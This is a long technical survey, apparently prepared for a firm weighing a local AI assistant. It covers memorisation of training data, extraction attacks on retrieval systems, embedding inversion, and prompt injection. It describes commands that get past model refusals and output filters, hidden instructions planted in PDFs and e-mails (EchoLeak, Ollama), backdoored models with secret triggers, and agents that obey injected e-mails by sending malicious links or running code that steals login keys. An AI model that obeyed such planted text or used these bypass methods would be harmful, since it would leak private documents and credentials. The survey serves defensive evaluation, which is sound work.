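Private training restrains everything the model learns, shared patterns included. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed a method, TRAP (target reference advantage penalty), to restrain only what comes from particular records. They split the training data into two halves and train a reference model on one half. They then train the model they intend to use on the other half, comparing its probability for each token with the reference's. Both models can learn how seals fail. Only one has seen Jane Doe's number, so its probability for those digits climbs above the reference's, and the penalty acts there. For each token, training minimises

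$$-\log p_\theta+w\,\max\!\big(0,\ \log p_\theta-\log p_{\text{ref}}-\tau\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' probabilities for the token given the text before it, $\tau$ is the lead the model may have without penalty, and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. Below the threshold, training proceeds as usual. Above it, $w=1$ removes any incentive to raise the probability further, and a larger $w$ pushes it back down. If a secret has $L$ tokens and each stays within the threshold, the model gives the secret at most $e^{L\tau}$ times the probability the reference gives it. The penalty discourages larger leads but does not rule them out, so this is not a guarantee like that of differential privacy.

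In the favourite-number test, TRAP combined with LoRA cut the leakage score from nearly 1 to between 0.11 and 0.16, compared with 0.11 for an untrained model. The loss on unseen records was no higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, because LoRA alone lowered it and the penalty raised it only very slightly. Private training at budgets that reduced leakage to a similar level multiplied the loss by 4 to 18. On the medical cases with an 8-billion-parameter model, TRAP cut leakage to about half and barely raised the loss, though the figures are rough because there were only 20 training cases. Dropout, weight decay and most other standard remedies for overfitting hardly reduced memorisation unless they also ruined the model.

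The finished model learns from only half the data, and nobody has yet tested TRAP against an attacker who adapts to it. The firm would also have to keep all of a customer's tickets in the same half. If it divided the tickets at random, a customer with 50 tickets would almost certainly have some in each half. Both models would then learn the number, and the penalty would treat it as shared knowledge.

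In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) also compare two models, but they do so when the system answers. Their method first keeps the most influential changes from fine-tuning and resets the rest to the base model's values. For each possible next token, it then rescales the two fine-tuned models' probabilities, so that one large spike does not distort the rest, and takes the smaller. In their example, one model gives a memorised digit a probability of 0.91 and the other gives every digit 0.1. The rescaled combination gives the memorised digit 0.15, whereas an older rule without the rescaling gives 0.53. For seven such digits in a row, the chance of producing the whole number is about 52% with the first model alone, 1.2% with the older rule and 2 in a million with the rescaling. Segal and colleagues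 report no observable loss of quality. But the protection exists only while the system combines the models, so a thief who copies the weights can directly query the model that memorised the data.

### Changing the data before training

The simplest precaution is to remove duplicate tickets, though the same number can still appear in different tickets. Noor and colleagues' curves suggest that cutting ten copies to one would have reduced extraction from Llama from 64% to zero, but the Enron result shows that one copy can be enough for extraction under harsher settings.

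Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared several ways of cleaning the data, using models of 4 and 20 billion parameters. They generated 5,000 synthetic patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented medicine name as the secret and included in up to 64 copies. They then measured the probability the fine-tuned model assigned to each secret name, which is higher when the model has memorised it.

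Removing names, addresses and phone numbers with an automatic filter gave little protection, because the filter left in medicines, which are not identifiers. This shows that a ticket stripped of its contact details can still reveal the unusual fault that identifies a client. The test did not measure how well such filters protect phone numbers. Differentially private training at $\varepsilon=8$ kept the model from assigning high probability to the secrets, even when the training data contained many copies of them, but it made the model substantially less capable.

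The best compromise was to have another language model rewrite every record and replace rare details with plausible invented ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the fine-tuned model still assigned the secrets a low probability, even when the original record occurred many times. But a firm that sent its tickets to GPT-5.5 would give an outside provider the data it wanted to keep in-house, and a small open-weight rewriter that the firm could run itself protected the secrets less well. Rewriting also changes facts. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, the rewriter replaced the invented medicine with a real cancer drug. If it changed seal types in the tickets in the same way, an assistant trained on them would be of little use to an engineer.

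### Later fine-tuning and tampered base models

A model may retain private data that it no longer repeats. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on names and e-mail addresses from the Enron collection and then on unrelated Wikipedia text, after which the models gave fewer of the addresses correctly. The attacker, who had the weights but none of the original data, asked each model for people's addresses and kept the 50 answers the model rated most probable, without knowing whether they were correct. Fine-tuning on those 50 answers increased the number of addresses recovered in all six models tested, by 6 to 21 of the 100 targets. In GPT-2 Medium, the number rose from 42 to 63.

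The researchers applied the same adapters to a copy of the model that had never seen the targets, to check that the extra training had not just made the model better at guessing addresses. The copy got 13 addresses right both with and without the adapters, which shows how guessable e-mail addresses are. The method worked much worse when the researchers paired names with random values, so a phone number is probably safer from it than an address built from someone's name. It also recovered almost no additional targets after the model had been trained specifically to forget them.

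The attack requires a copy of the weights, or permission to fine-tune the model. An ordinary update could conceivably have some of the same effect by accident, because 50 answers chosen at random also raised recovery, from 42 to 53. Unrelated text lowered it, so the main concern would be updates that resemble the old data, such as another year of tickets.

A supplier can modify a base model so that it leaks more of the private data a customer later trains it on. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Rashid and others in which the attacker does this with machine unlearning, a technique meant to make models forget. The hidden-trigger attack of Che and colleagues requires control of the training run, but this attacker only has to publish the modified model, which the firm then fine-tunes on its own server. The change is in the numbers that make up the model, so a scan for malicious code in the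 model file would not find it.

Differential privacy still limits the damage, because its bound holds whatever weights training starts from, provided the supplier did not already have the tickets. Noor and colleagues observed no extraction of secrets with 50 copies, but that result is less dependable here because the bound does not cover it and they started from models that had not been tampered with.

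### Laboratory secrets and real tickets

None of these experiments attacked a model that an organisation had trained for its own use, and most used models far smaller than the 30-billion-parameter one that the firm might run. It isn't clear whether larger models leak more or less. When Al Sahili and colleagues extracted pretraining text, success rose from 20% with a 125-million-parameter model to 71% with one of 6 billion, on passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in models fine-tuned with early stopping. Zhao and colleagues used a 20-billion-parameter model, but they measured the probability the model assigned to the secrets and did not try to extract them.

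The planted secrets probably make extraction look easier than it would be from real tickets. Noor and colleagues trained their models to give each secret when told to fill in the missing private field, and the attacker then used the same instruction, which real support tickets don't contain.

All the extraction rates also apply only to an attacker who knows the text just before the secret, or at least whose details to ask for. Someone who had the exact text of Jane Doe's ticket up to her phone number would usually have the number already, but many organisations fill in tickets from a template. If every ticket begins with the customer's name followed by "contact telephone", an attacker needs only the name to reconstruct the context. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave the model only the applicant's name and application number, without the job application itself,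 and could still detect memorisation of the applicant's details.

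## Experiments on extracting documents from retrieval systems

To extract a phone number from a fine-tuned model, an attacker usually has to know the text that came before it. Attacking the retrieval system requires much less prior knowledge, because the attacker only has to get the system to retrieve the right documents and the model to repeat them.

### The two parts of an extraction query

Most published attacks combine two pieces of text in each question. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, call them the information and the command. The information steers the search, so a sentence about pump warranties brings up passages on that subject. The command tells the model to repeat the retrieved passages word for word instead of answering from them. The attacker can reuse the same command throughout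 the attack but changes the information in every question so that the search reaches new parts of the store.

Either part can fail while the other works. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six attacks with 200 questions each and found that the total leakage was close to a simple product:

$$\text{leakage}\approx\text{share of questions the model obeys}\times\text{share of retrievals that are new}$$

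Leakage here means the number of distinct passages extracted, as a share of the most that 200 questions could return. In one test, the store held 577,401 Enron e-mails and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the answers. The model followed the command used in the attack from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) 99.0% of the time, and 85.7% of the attack's retrievals were new. Multiplying these rates gives 84.8%, close to the measured leakage of 83.2%. With the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, the same command worked only 12% of the time and leakage fell to 6.8%.

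Another attack, RAG-Thief, extracted 3.3% with GPT-5.1 and 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3, so the earlier result does not make DeepSeek-V3 the safer choice. Much of the difference between models comes from which command they follow, so an organisation learns very little from testing its assistant with one command and seeing it refuse.

### Reaching new parts of the store

Qi and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the search text. Their stores held about 517,000 Enron e-mails, 112,000 medical consultations, 26,000 Harry Potter items and 1,300 Pokémon entries. They used three embedding models for the search and four language models for the answers, and they scored the two stages separately. The score for the search is

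$$\frac{\text{distinct passages retrieved}}{\text{all passages retrieved, counting repeats}}$$

which shows how few questions an attack wastes, not how much of the store it reaches. These are the averages over the four stores, in per cent, with and without a rule that discards passages too dissimilar to the question:

| How the attack chooses its search text | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
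| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Random sentences written by a language model | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Tokens fitted to a randomly chosen embedding | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| Tokens fitted to be far from everything extracted so far (DGEA) | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| New topics alternating with continuations of extracted passages (CopyBreak) | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| Ordinary questions about related topics (IKEA) | 24.5 | 31.3 |

Applying the threshold raises the score for ordinary questions, probably because it removes poor matches from the total and so increases the share of new ones.

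DGEA did well enough to lead only when the attacker's embedding model was the same as the system's. The attack uses an embedding model to calculate which direction to move in. Its questions are strings of tokens rather than sentences, and a string that one model places far from the extracted passages may be placed somewhere quite different by another. Questions in natural language worked about equally well whether or not the models matched. An attacker may still guess the right model, because many systems use one of a few popular embedding models that anyone can download.

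All six attacks improved when Qi and colleagues made each new question differ from the earlier questions as well as from the extracted passages. The score for tokens fitted to random embeddings rose from 56.9% to 71.8%, and the score for ordinary questions from 24.5% to 35.5%.

The way an organisation splits its documents also affects how much an attacker can extract. Fixed-length chunks with some overlap gave the attacker the least private information per token retrieved, because the overlaps repeat text and the cuts break up records. Storing facts as short triplets (client, has fault, leaking seal) gave the most, because the triplets contained little besides the facts themselves.

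### ALDEN, step by step

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that estimates what a document store is about while extracting its contents. The attacker starts with ten topic words, such as "appointment" and "loan". A small language model on the attacker's own computer turns some of these words into a natural-sounding question. The attacker then adds a command to the question and sends both.

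A program then picks the repeated text out of the answer, throws away anything too similar to what it already has, and collects keywords from the rest. It groups keywords with similar embeddings and takes the most central word of each group as a topic. It estimates how much of the store concerns each topic from the share of all keywords in that group.

To choose the next question, the program starts with the topic that has the largest estimated share and adds topics as far as possible from those already chosen. The small model drafts a question for each topic. The program scores each draft by multiplying the estimated share of its topics by a measure of how little it overlaps with earlier questions, then sends the draft with the highest score. The overlap measure keeps the program from repeatedly sending questions about the most common topics in the store. A decay rule meant to reduce the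 weight of frequent topics serves the same purpose.

Lyu and colleagues sent 250 questions to a system that retrieved three passages for each, so the model received at most 750 passages, counting repeats. Yet they report up to 1,714 leaked chunks, 688 of them unique, so these can't be whole passages counted once per retrieval. The published algorithm adds up the pieces the program parses from each answer, so one passage may well count several times, but they never define the unit. The totals can therefore be used to compare attacks that the researchers counted in the same way, but not to calculate what share of the store leaked. If the store held the whole collection of 200,000 medical dialogues, though, the 688 unique pieces came from at most 0.34% of it.

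When GPT-4 wrote the answers, ALDEN extracted 636 unique pieces from the medical store, while the best of five earlier attacks, from *Pirates of the RAG*, extracted 486. The gap was much wider for personal data. When the attacker searched the medical store for items such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, 92% of ALDEN's questions produced at least one, compared with no more than 17% for any earlier attack. In the Enron e-mails, ALDEN found 735 such items and the best earlier attack found 324.

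The attack takes little time or money. Each round took 20 to 26 seconds, so 250 rounds take less than two hours, and using a commercial model to write the questions cost about two cents in total. Giving the program the store's true distribution of topics improved the results only slightly, which suggests that the attack would work almost as well for an outsider who has to estimate it.

A case study in the paper lists chronos-t5-large among the language models that answered questions and leaked text. Amazon released that model for forecasting time series, so at least that row of results can't be right as reported.

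### Getting past a refusal

Some models refuse to repeat documents, particularly if their developers have told them not to. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SECRET, an attack that automates the search for a command that gets past these refusals. One language model proposes commands, and a scoring model rates how much each of the target system's responses looks like a faithful copy. The first model then receives the best attempts as examples to improve on. In tests against one target, the search took fewer than 16 questions on average. For a model that refuses everything, the search starts from a command that already worked on a more compliant model.

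For the other half of the query, the attack uses random public text until the system returns a new document. It then writes texts that resemble this document but include details from elsewhere, to find the document's neighbours. When new documents stop appearing, it goes back to random text. The researchers also considered always moving away from everything already extracted, as DGEA does, but found this worse than random text when the attacker does not know the embedding model.

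They built stores of 1,000 documents and retrieved ten for each question, so that 100 perfect questions could have emptied a store. The table gives the percentage of medical records extracted after 300 questions. The other attacks are four earlier ones and one that the researchers adapted themselves:

| Model writing the answers | Best of five other attacks | SECRET | Best other attack, with secrecy instruction | SECRET, with secrecy instruction |
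|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.1 | 36.5 | 0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.3 | 49.1 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.2 | 48.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 17.8 | 49.4 |

To check whether the models had memorised these public texts, the researchers also ran the attack without a store and extracted nothing.

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no language model on the attacker's side. A program alters words in passages it has already extracted until the result is different enough to retrieve new ones. It recovered up to 96.9% of a test store within a fixed number of questions.

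### Questions that look harmless

An attacker can also extract documents without commanding the system to reveal them. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents IKEA, an attack that uses natural-looking questions built from keywords related to the document store. It drops keywords that yield nothing useful and tries others close to those that produce informative answers.

IKEA reproduces documents less accurately because, without a command to copy, the model blends the retrieved passages into an ordinary answer. In two medical document stores, one in Chinese and one in Vietnamese, Qi and colleagues measured a word-for-word overlap of 0.2% and 2% between IKEA's answers and the retrieved passages, compared with 53% to 100% for attacks with a command. Zhang and colleagues also list results for IKEA, but they added a copying command to make the attacks comparable, so those figures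 are for a different attack.

An answer can leak confidential information even if it has little overlap with the source document. A contractor who asks the engineering firm's assistant what discount a certain client gets doesn't need the contract's exact wording. A salesperson might ask the same question on any working day, so whether the answer is a leak depends on who asked, and a filter can't detect that from the question alone.

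### What four defences achieved

Qi and colleagues tested four defences: a similarity threshold during the search, a secrecy instruction in the system prompt, an instruction to summarise, and a filter that blocks suspicious questions before the search.

The similarity threshold works best against unnatural questions. It cut DGEA's search score from 60.9% to 24.0%, but CopyBreak's only from 26.5% to 22.4%. DGEA's token strings typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the passages they retrieved, while the more natural questions of CopyBreak and IKEA had about 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but it would also hurt ordinary users, because the system's ability to find relevant passages fell steeply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. In tests by He and colleagues, a threshold strict enough to remove about half of the relevant documents still let SECRET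 extract 24.6% of the store in 100 questions, compared with about 29% without the defence.

A secrecy instruction takes almost no effort to add, and in the table above it completely stopped the older attacks on two of the four models. It made hardly any difference to SECRET, which searches for a command that works despite the instruction. Three other wordings did no better. The instruction also had little effect on IKEA in the benchmark, because IKEA uses only questions that the instruction allows. If the firm used such an instruction, the model might refuse to quote a contract clause exactly for an engineer but still answer a patient attacker's questions.

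The results for summarising seem to contradict each other. In the Vietnamese store, summarising cut word-for-word copying from 100% to 4% for one attack and from 99% to 13% for another. When He and colleagues had a second model summarise the documents before the answering model saw them, SECRET's extraction rate fell from 45.5% to zero. But Lyu and colleagues found that summarising barely reduced what ALDEN extracted. The most likely explanation is that the studies counted different things. He and colleagues counted a document only if the output was nearly identical to it, which a summary never is. ALDEN's program collects pieces of information, including phone numbers and addresses, which a summary may keep. He and colleagues' summaries remained very close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, which supports this explanation.

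Summaries also made the assistant's answers worse. When GPT-5.4 compared answers based on summaries with answers based on the full documents, it chose the summary-based ones only about 20% of the time. Rephrasing the documents instead harmed the answers less (GPT-5.4 chose them 37% of the time), but SECRET still extracted 36.7% of the store.

Blocking suspicious questions produced the largest drop in leakage from known attacks. Zhang and colleagues put a small language model in front of the system to detect and remove extraction commands. In a store of financial texts, leakage from one attack fell from 57.5% to 0.2%. They then rewrote the command so that copying the passages looked like a step in a harmless reasoning task, and leakage rose to 59.6% with the filter still running. A second filter, which compared the answer with the retrieved passages, reduced it to 26.5%. SNAPRAG also got past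 a system that screened both questions and answers, extracting between 50.7% and 96.3% of the store on four of five protected targets.

Filters on the answer look for text that resembles the stored documents, so an attacker can evade them by asking the model to disguise the copied text in some simple way and then undoing the disguise. He and colleagues completely evaded two such filters this way, with little loss in the amount extracted. Stricter filters on the question produce false alarms. A specialised detector called DataSentinel caught the commands that SECRET had developed for two of the four models, but it also flagged 96.1% of a set of long, harmless prompts, too many for practical use.

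Qi and colleagues also tried rewriting the entire store in advance, so that the original wording could not be copied. This reduced the similarity in meaning more than either summarising or the secrecy instruction did. They tested it only on the two small stores, because they estimated that rewriting the Enron e-mails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. The firm would also have to rewrite every new document.

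### Turning embeddings back into text

All of these attacks go through the assistant. A thief could instead copy the vector store, which usually contains the passages as well as their embeddings. Some organisations keep the passages in a separate, better protected database, so the thief would have to recover the text from the embeddings alone, as in the attacks that Zhou and colleagues cite.

Nobody can run an embedding model backwards, but anyone who has the same model can check a guess. If $e$ is the stolen embedding and $E$ the embedding model, the attacker wants a text $x$ that makes

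$$\cos\big(E(x),e\big)$$

as large as possible. A crude method is to start with arbitrary tokens and swap them one at a time, keeping each change that brings the embedding closer to $e$. Two of the attacks in Qi and colleagues' benchmark build their search text like this, and what comes out is mostly gibberish. Many meaningless strings have nearly the same embedding as a real sentence.

The attacker therefore needs a method that favours real sentences, such as a language model. To train one, the attacker computes the embedding of each passage in any large collection of public text and trains the model to produce the passage from its embedding. Training requires no stolen text. Given a stolen embedding $e$, the trained model writes a first draft. The attacker computes the draft's embedding, and a model trained to make corrections uses the difference between that embedding and $e$ to revise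 the draft. Repeating this step brings the text closer to the original.

An embedding is large enough to hold a passage of text. One embedding model in the benchmark produces 768 numbers, which take up 3,072 bytes at the usual precision, while 200 words of English take up about 1,200 bytes. But embedding models are trained to place similar meanings close together, not to keep every character. An embedding is therefore more likely to preserve the subject of a passage than a serial number in it, and a short passage is easier to recover than a long one.

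A thief who doesn't know which embedding model the firm used can rule out many candidates by the length of the lists. If that isn't enough to identify the model, the thief would have to translate the embeddings into those of a model they have. This is plausible in principle because different embedding models tend to place the same texts close together, which is also why natural questions worked across different models in the benchmark. Adding random noise to the stored embeddings would make recovery harder, but it also makes the search worse. When Lyu and colleagues tested noise as a defence against ALDEN, the levels that helped substantially were too high for practical use.

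A firm should therefore keep embeddings, including any backups, as confidential as the documents themselves. If it runs its language model in-house but stores its embeddings in a vector database hosted by another company, it has given that company much of the information it meant to keep private.

### From test stores to a company's shared drive

Many of these experiments used language models that were old by late 2026, but newer models also leak. The best attack on the Enron store reached 88.3% leakage with Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2% with GPT-5.1. Zhang and colleagues found that models that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions also obeyed extraction commands more often, with a correlation of 0.58. A correlation across a dozen or so models is weak evidence about any particular one, and developers can train models to refuse. However, most organisations want a model that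 follows instructions well.

A high leakage percentage can represent a small share of a large store. Zhang and colleagues' settings returned five e-mails per question, so 200 questions could return at most 1,000, and a leakage of 83.2% corresponds to about 830 e-mails, or 0.14% of the 577,401 in the store. SECRET's 34% to 49% refers to stores of only 1,000 documents. An attacker can extract more by asking more questions, but at a falling rate. In a longer run, apparently on a medical collection of 3,633 documents, the attack from *Pirates of the RAG* covered 30% of the store after 500 questions, 63% after 2,000 and 84% after 6,000. At the engineering firm, whose drive would be far larger, thousands of questions from one contractor should attract attention.

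An attacker rarely wants the whole drive. Someone who wants one client's contracts can put the client's name in every question, and a few dozen answers may be enough. Experiments that measure coverage provide little evidence about such targeted attacks, and ALDEN's search for personal data is the closest test of them.

Some evidence comes from systems in real use. He et al. cite a 2024 study that extracted text from the document stores of 25 customised versions of ChatGPT with at most two questions each. They also cite an analysis that found 618 of 1,331 such assistants leaking files, which included a bank's internal audit records. The makers of these assistants had opened them to outsiders, often without much thought about the files behind them, so they resemble customer chatbots more than internal assistants that require a login.

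The firm's assistant is also an agent, so the attacker's text does not go straight to the search. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the model first decides whether to search and then writes the search terms itself, so it may drop or distort the part meant to steer the search. This makes the attacks above less predictable, but they remain possible. A supplier could also create another way to leak documents by tampering with the model. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a tampered model that responds to a secret trigger by outputting the retrieved documents in encoded form, which a filter looking for copied text would probably miss.

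The experiments differ from a real firm most in who may read which documents. In the experiments, one attacker questions one undivided store, and every document in it counts as a secret. Real staff may read some documents and not others. Suppose a contractor may open 3,000 of the firm's files. If the assistant searches only those, even a perfect extraction attack retrieves nothing the contractor couldn't already open. The attack might still be useful to them, for example if the firm monitors bulk downloads from the drive but not conversations with the assistant. An intruder with a director's password would also get everything the director can read. But if the assistant searches the whole drive for every user, the contractor is in the same position as the attackers in these experiments.

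## Experiments on hidden instructions in documents

The extraction attacks above require someone who can question the assistant. With prompt injection, an outsider with no login or network access to the server can obtain the same documents by hiding instructions in an e-mail, web page or shared file that the assistant reads. The question comes from an employee who is unaware of the attack.

### From a supplier's quotation to the attacker's server

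Suppose the supplier's quotation mentioned earlier is for pump seals and has a paragraph in tiny white type below its price list. The employee who saves the PDF doesn't see the paragraph, but the indexing software reads it like any other text.

Three weeks later, an engineer asks the assistant what the firm charges a client for replacement seals. The hidden paragraph also mentions seal prices, so the search returns it along with a passage from the client's contract. The paragraph contains an instruction to add the contract price to the answer in a particular form, and the model may follow it.

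The price can then leave the firm in several ways. A web address can carry extra text, and a web server usually records the full address of every request. If the answer contains a link whose address includes the price, the attacker receives the price when the engineer clicks. If the answer contains an image at such an address, the browser requests the image without a click. An assistant with tools can also e-mail the price or use a web search tool to fetch an address that includes it.

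The theft succeeds only if the text enters the store, the search returns it, the model obeys it, the model can access private data, and there is a way to send that data out. Preventing any one of these stops the theft. For example, the firm could leave suppliers' files out of the index, or answer questions about them with an assistant that cannot open contracts. If the chat page displays answers as plain text and no tool can connect to outside systems, the price reaches only the engineer's screen. Willison (2025), the software developer who named prompt injection, reduces the list to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a means of sending data out.

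A measure that only makes one step of the attack less likely is weaker than one that blocks the step, because the attacker can try again with another quotation. Blocking the route by which data leaves also doesn't stop planted text from making the model's answer wrong.

### The flaws in Ollama's chat window

PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, demonstrates the attack on Ollama's desktop app in *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* (2026). In its test, a user asked the app about an online guide that contained instructions in white one-point type. The instructions got the model to write HTML, the code used for web pages, and the app displayed it as a working page instead of text. A page from the attacker's server then covered the whole app with a login prompt, and the attacker received whatever the user typed. Closing and reopening the app did not remove the page.

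PromptArmor also found three ways to take data without a click: an image, other HTML that loads external content, and the app's web search tool. In the last case, the model requested an address containing data from documents the user had uploaded earlier. The app never asked the user to approve anything. PromptArmor reported the flaws in December 2025, followed up four times, and published them in May 2026 after receiving no reply. PromptArmor does not report that anyone has used them in a real attack.

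The model's location made no difference, because the weakness was in the program that handled its output. In *Local models do not stop data exfiltration*, PromptArmor recommends showing that output as plain text, removing active code from it, or setting a content security policy, which lists the servers a page may contact. The article also lists 20 flaws that PromptArmor found in AI products. None of the flaws depended on where the model ran, and nine involved a screen that displayed the model's output unsafely.

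The damage an injection does depends mainly on what the assistant can do. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* (2026) compares two products. Tabstack, a cloud service that browses the web, followed a page's hidden instructions to paste the conversation into the attacker's form and submit it. Cotypist, which suggests words as a person types, runs entirely on the user's computer. Instructions in a local document changed its suggestions and could make the user's credentials appear in them. However, Cotypist could not send the credentials anywhere, and the user had to press a key to accept each suggestion.

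### EchoLeak and its local equivalent

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single e-mail from any outside sender could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a cloud assistant, leak data an employee could access. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how the team bypassed a series of safeguards.

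Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to spot prompt injection. The classifier missed the researchers' e-mail because it addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The researchers made the e-mail long and repeated the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that it was likely to be retrieved. A system that splits such an e-mail into passages gets one for each topic, so it retrieves the instructions for many different questions. The instructions were to provide the most sensitive information the model had access to.

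Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter did not recognise an alternative notation for links and images. The page could load images only from approved servers. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, fetched any address it received and so passed the data on to the attacker. The e-mail also contained an instruction never to refer to it, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

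The flaw has a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

Most of this chain would work against a local assistant. Its index also takes in outside e-mails and files, a long document is split into many passages, and the model receives planted and private passages together. For this reason, Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents in the prompt. The Teams service is specific to Microsoft, so an attacker would need another way to get data out, such as the flaws in Ollama's app.

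Repair and detection also differ between hosted and local systems. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and customers had nothing to install, whereas a firm that runs its own software has to wait for an update and then apply it. But a local operator can see more. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT, the provider's servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it. A request from a firm's own server crosses its own network, where the firm can log or block it.

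### Planted text in large document stores

A few planted texts can change a model's answers even among millions of documents. In an early test, described in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker planted five texts for each target question in a store of millions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an attack that needed only one text per question and worked better than earlier attacks.

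In *DenialRAG* (2026), the planted document names the correct answer, denies it and gives a reason to prefer a wrong one. This attack was the most successful of five on the open-weight model Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better on some of the eight models tested. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tests planted passages that mislead the model only when combined with a genuine document. A filter that examines each passage separately would probably miss them.

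These attacks plant false facts. At the engineering firm, one might lead the assistant to say that a seal is suitable for salt water. Stealing data requires planted instructions, which don't naturally resemble an employee's question, so a search based on that question may miss them. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted instructions in 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Without further preparation, the instructions never appeared in the search results.

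The researchers then put a short string $x$ in front of the instructions $d$, chosen to bring the embedding of the whole text as close as possible to that of an expected question $q$:

$$\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,d)\big)$$

Their program draws 5,000 random strings of ten tokens and calculates this score for each. It keeps the best fifth, counts which tokens occur at each position, and makes those tokens more likely in the next 5,000 strings. If $\hat p_i(v)$ is the share of the best strings that have token $v$ at position $i$, the new probability of drawing it there is

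$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v)=0.45\,p_i(v)+0.55\,\hat p_i(v)$$

The program stops after 30 rounds. With a commercial embedding model, this costs as little as 21 cents per question.

A single text prepared in this way reached the top five results almost every time in seven of the collections. In two harder ones, including the largest, strings of about 15 tokens succeeded more than 80% of the time. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, while the size of the collection had no visible effect. The firm's assistant would therefore be easiest to hijack on subjects that its drive barely covers.

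The attacker has to anticipate the question, though not its exact wording, and know or guess the embedding model. A string prepared with one small open-weight model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embeddings. Strings prepared with OpenAI's embeddings worked better on other models, at 74% on average. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results, either of which might make the attack harder. An attacker could write the headings in the EchoLeak e-mail without knowing the embedding model.

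Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after retrieval. They gave agents access to an Enron employee's e-mails, added one malicious e-mail for each of ten likely questions, and repeated the test five times. The search returned the malicious e-mail in at least 98% of cases. The percentages below show how often the agents then did what it asked:

| What the e-mail asked for | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
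|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16 | 4 |
| Send an e-mail containing a malicious link | 84 | 74 |
| Send such a link to all contacts | 98 | 84 |
| Run code that steals login keys (one agent) | 2 | 22 |
| Run code that steals login keys (several agents) | 80 | 36 |

GPT-4o almost always refused to run the code when a single agent handled the whole task, but usually ran it when several agents shared the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agent running the code had received it from another agent and never saw the e-mail. Both models were old by late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the table suggests that a model's refusal in one arrangement is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

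### Filters against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried to stop models from obeying planted text by marking outside text in the prompt, repeating the user's request after it, training the model to ignore instructions in it, or adding a classifier that removes suspicious passages. Many of these defences block almost all the attacks in a standard test set, but an attacker who knows about a defence can write a new attack designed to get past it.

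In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one method, a language model proposed variations of an attack and a program kept the ones that worked best. Two of the defences, marking outside text and repeating the request, had each held the success rate of standard attacks to as little as 1%, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three commercial or open classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. More than 500 people also competed to break defences, and between them they succeeded in every scenario.

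These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the classifiers' confidence scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker only a count of how often each version of the planted text worked. A language model used the counts to suggest why some versions had failed and to write a new one. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, PIGuard blocked every standard attack but let through 28% of the *AutoDojo* attacks. The tests are not directly comparable, but a firm that installs a public classifier probably faces something closer to the first kind of attacker, because anyone who guesses which classifier it uses can download it and practise.

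A model's own resistance to prompt injection also fails more often when an attacker can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred would have been more than 99%, so some cases probably resisted nearly every attempt, though most did not.

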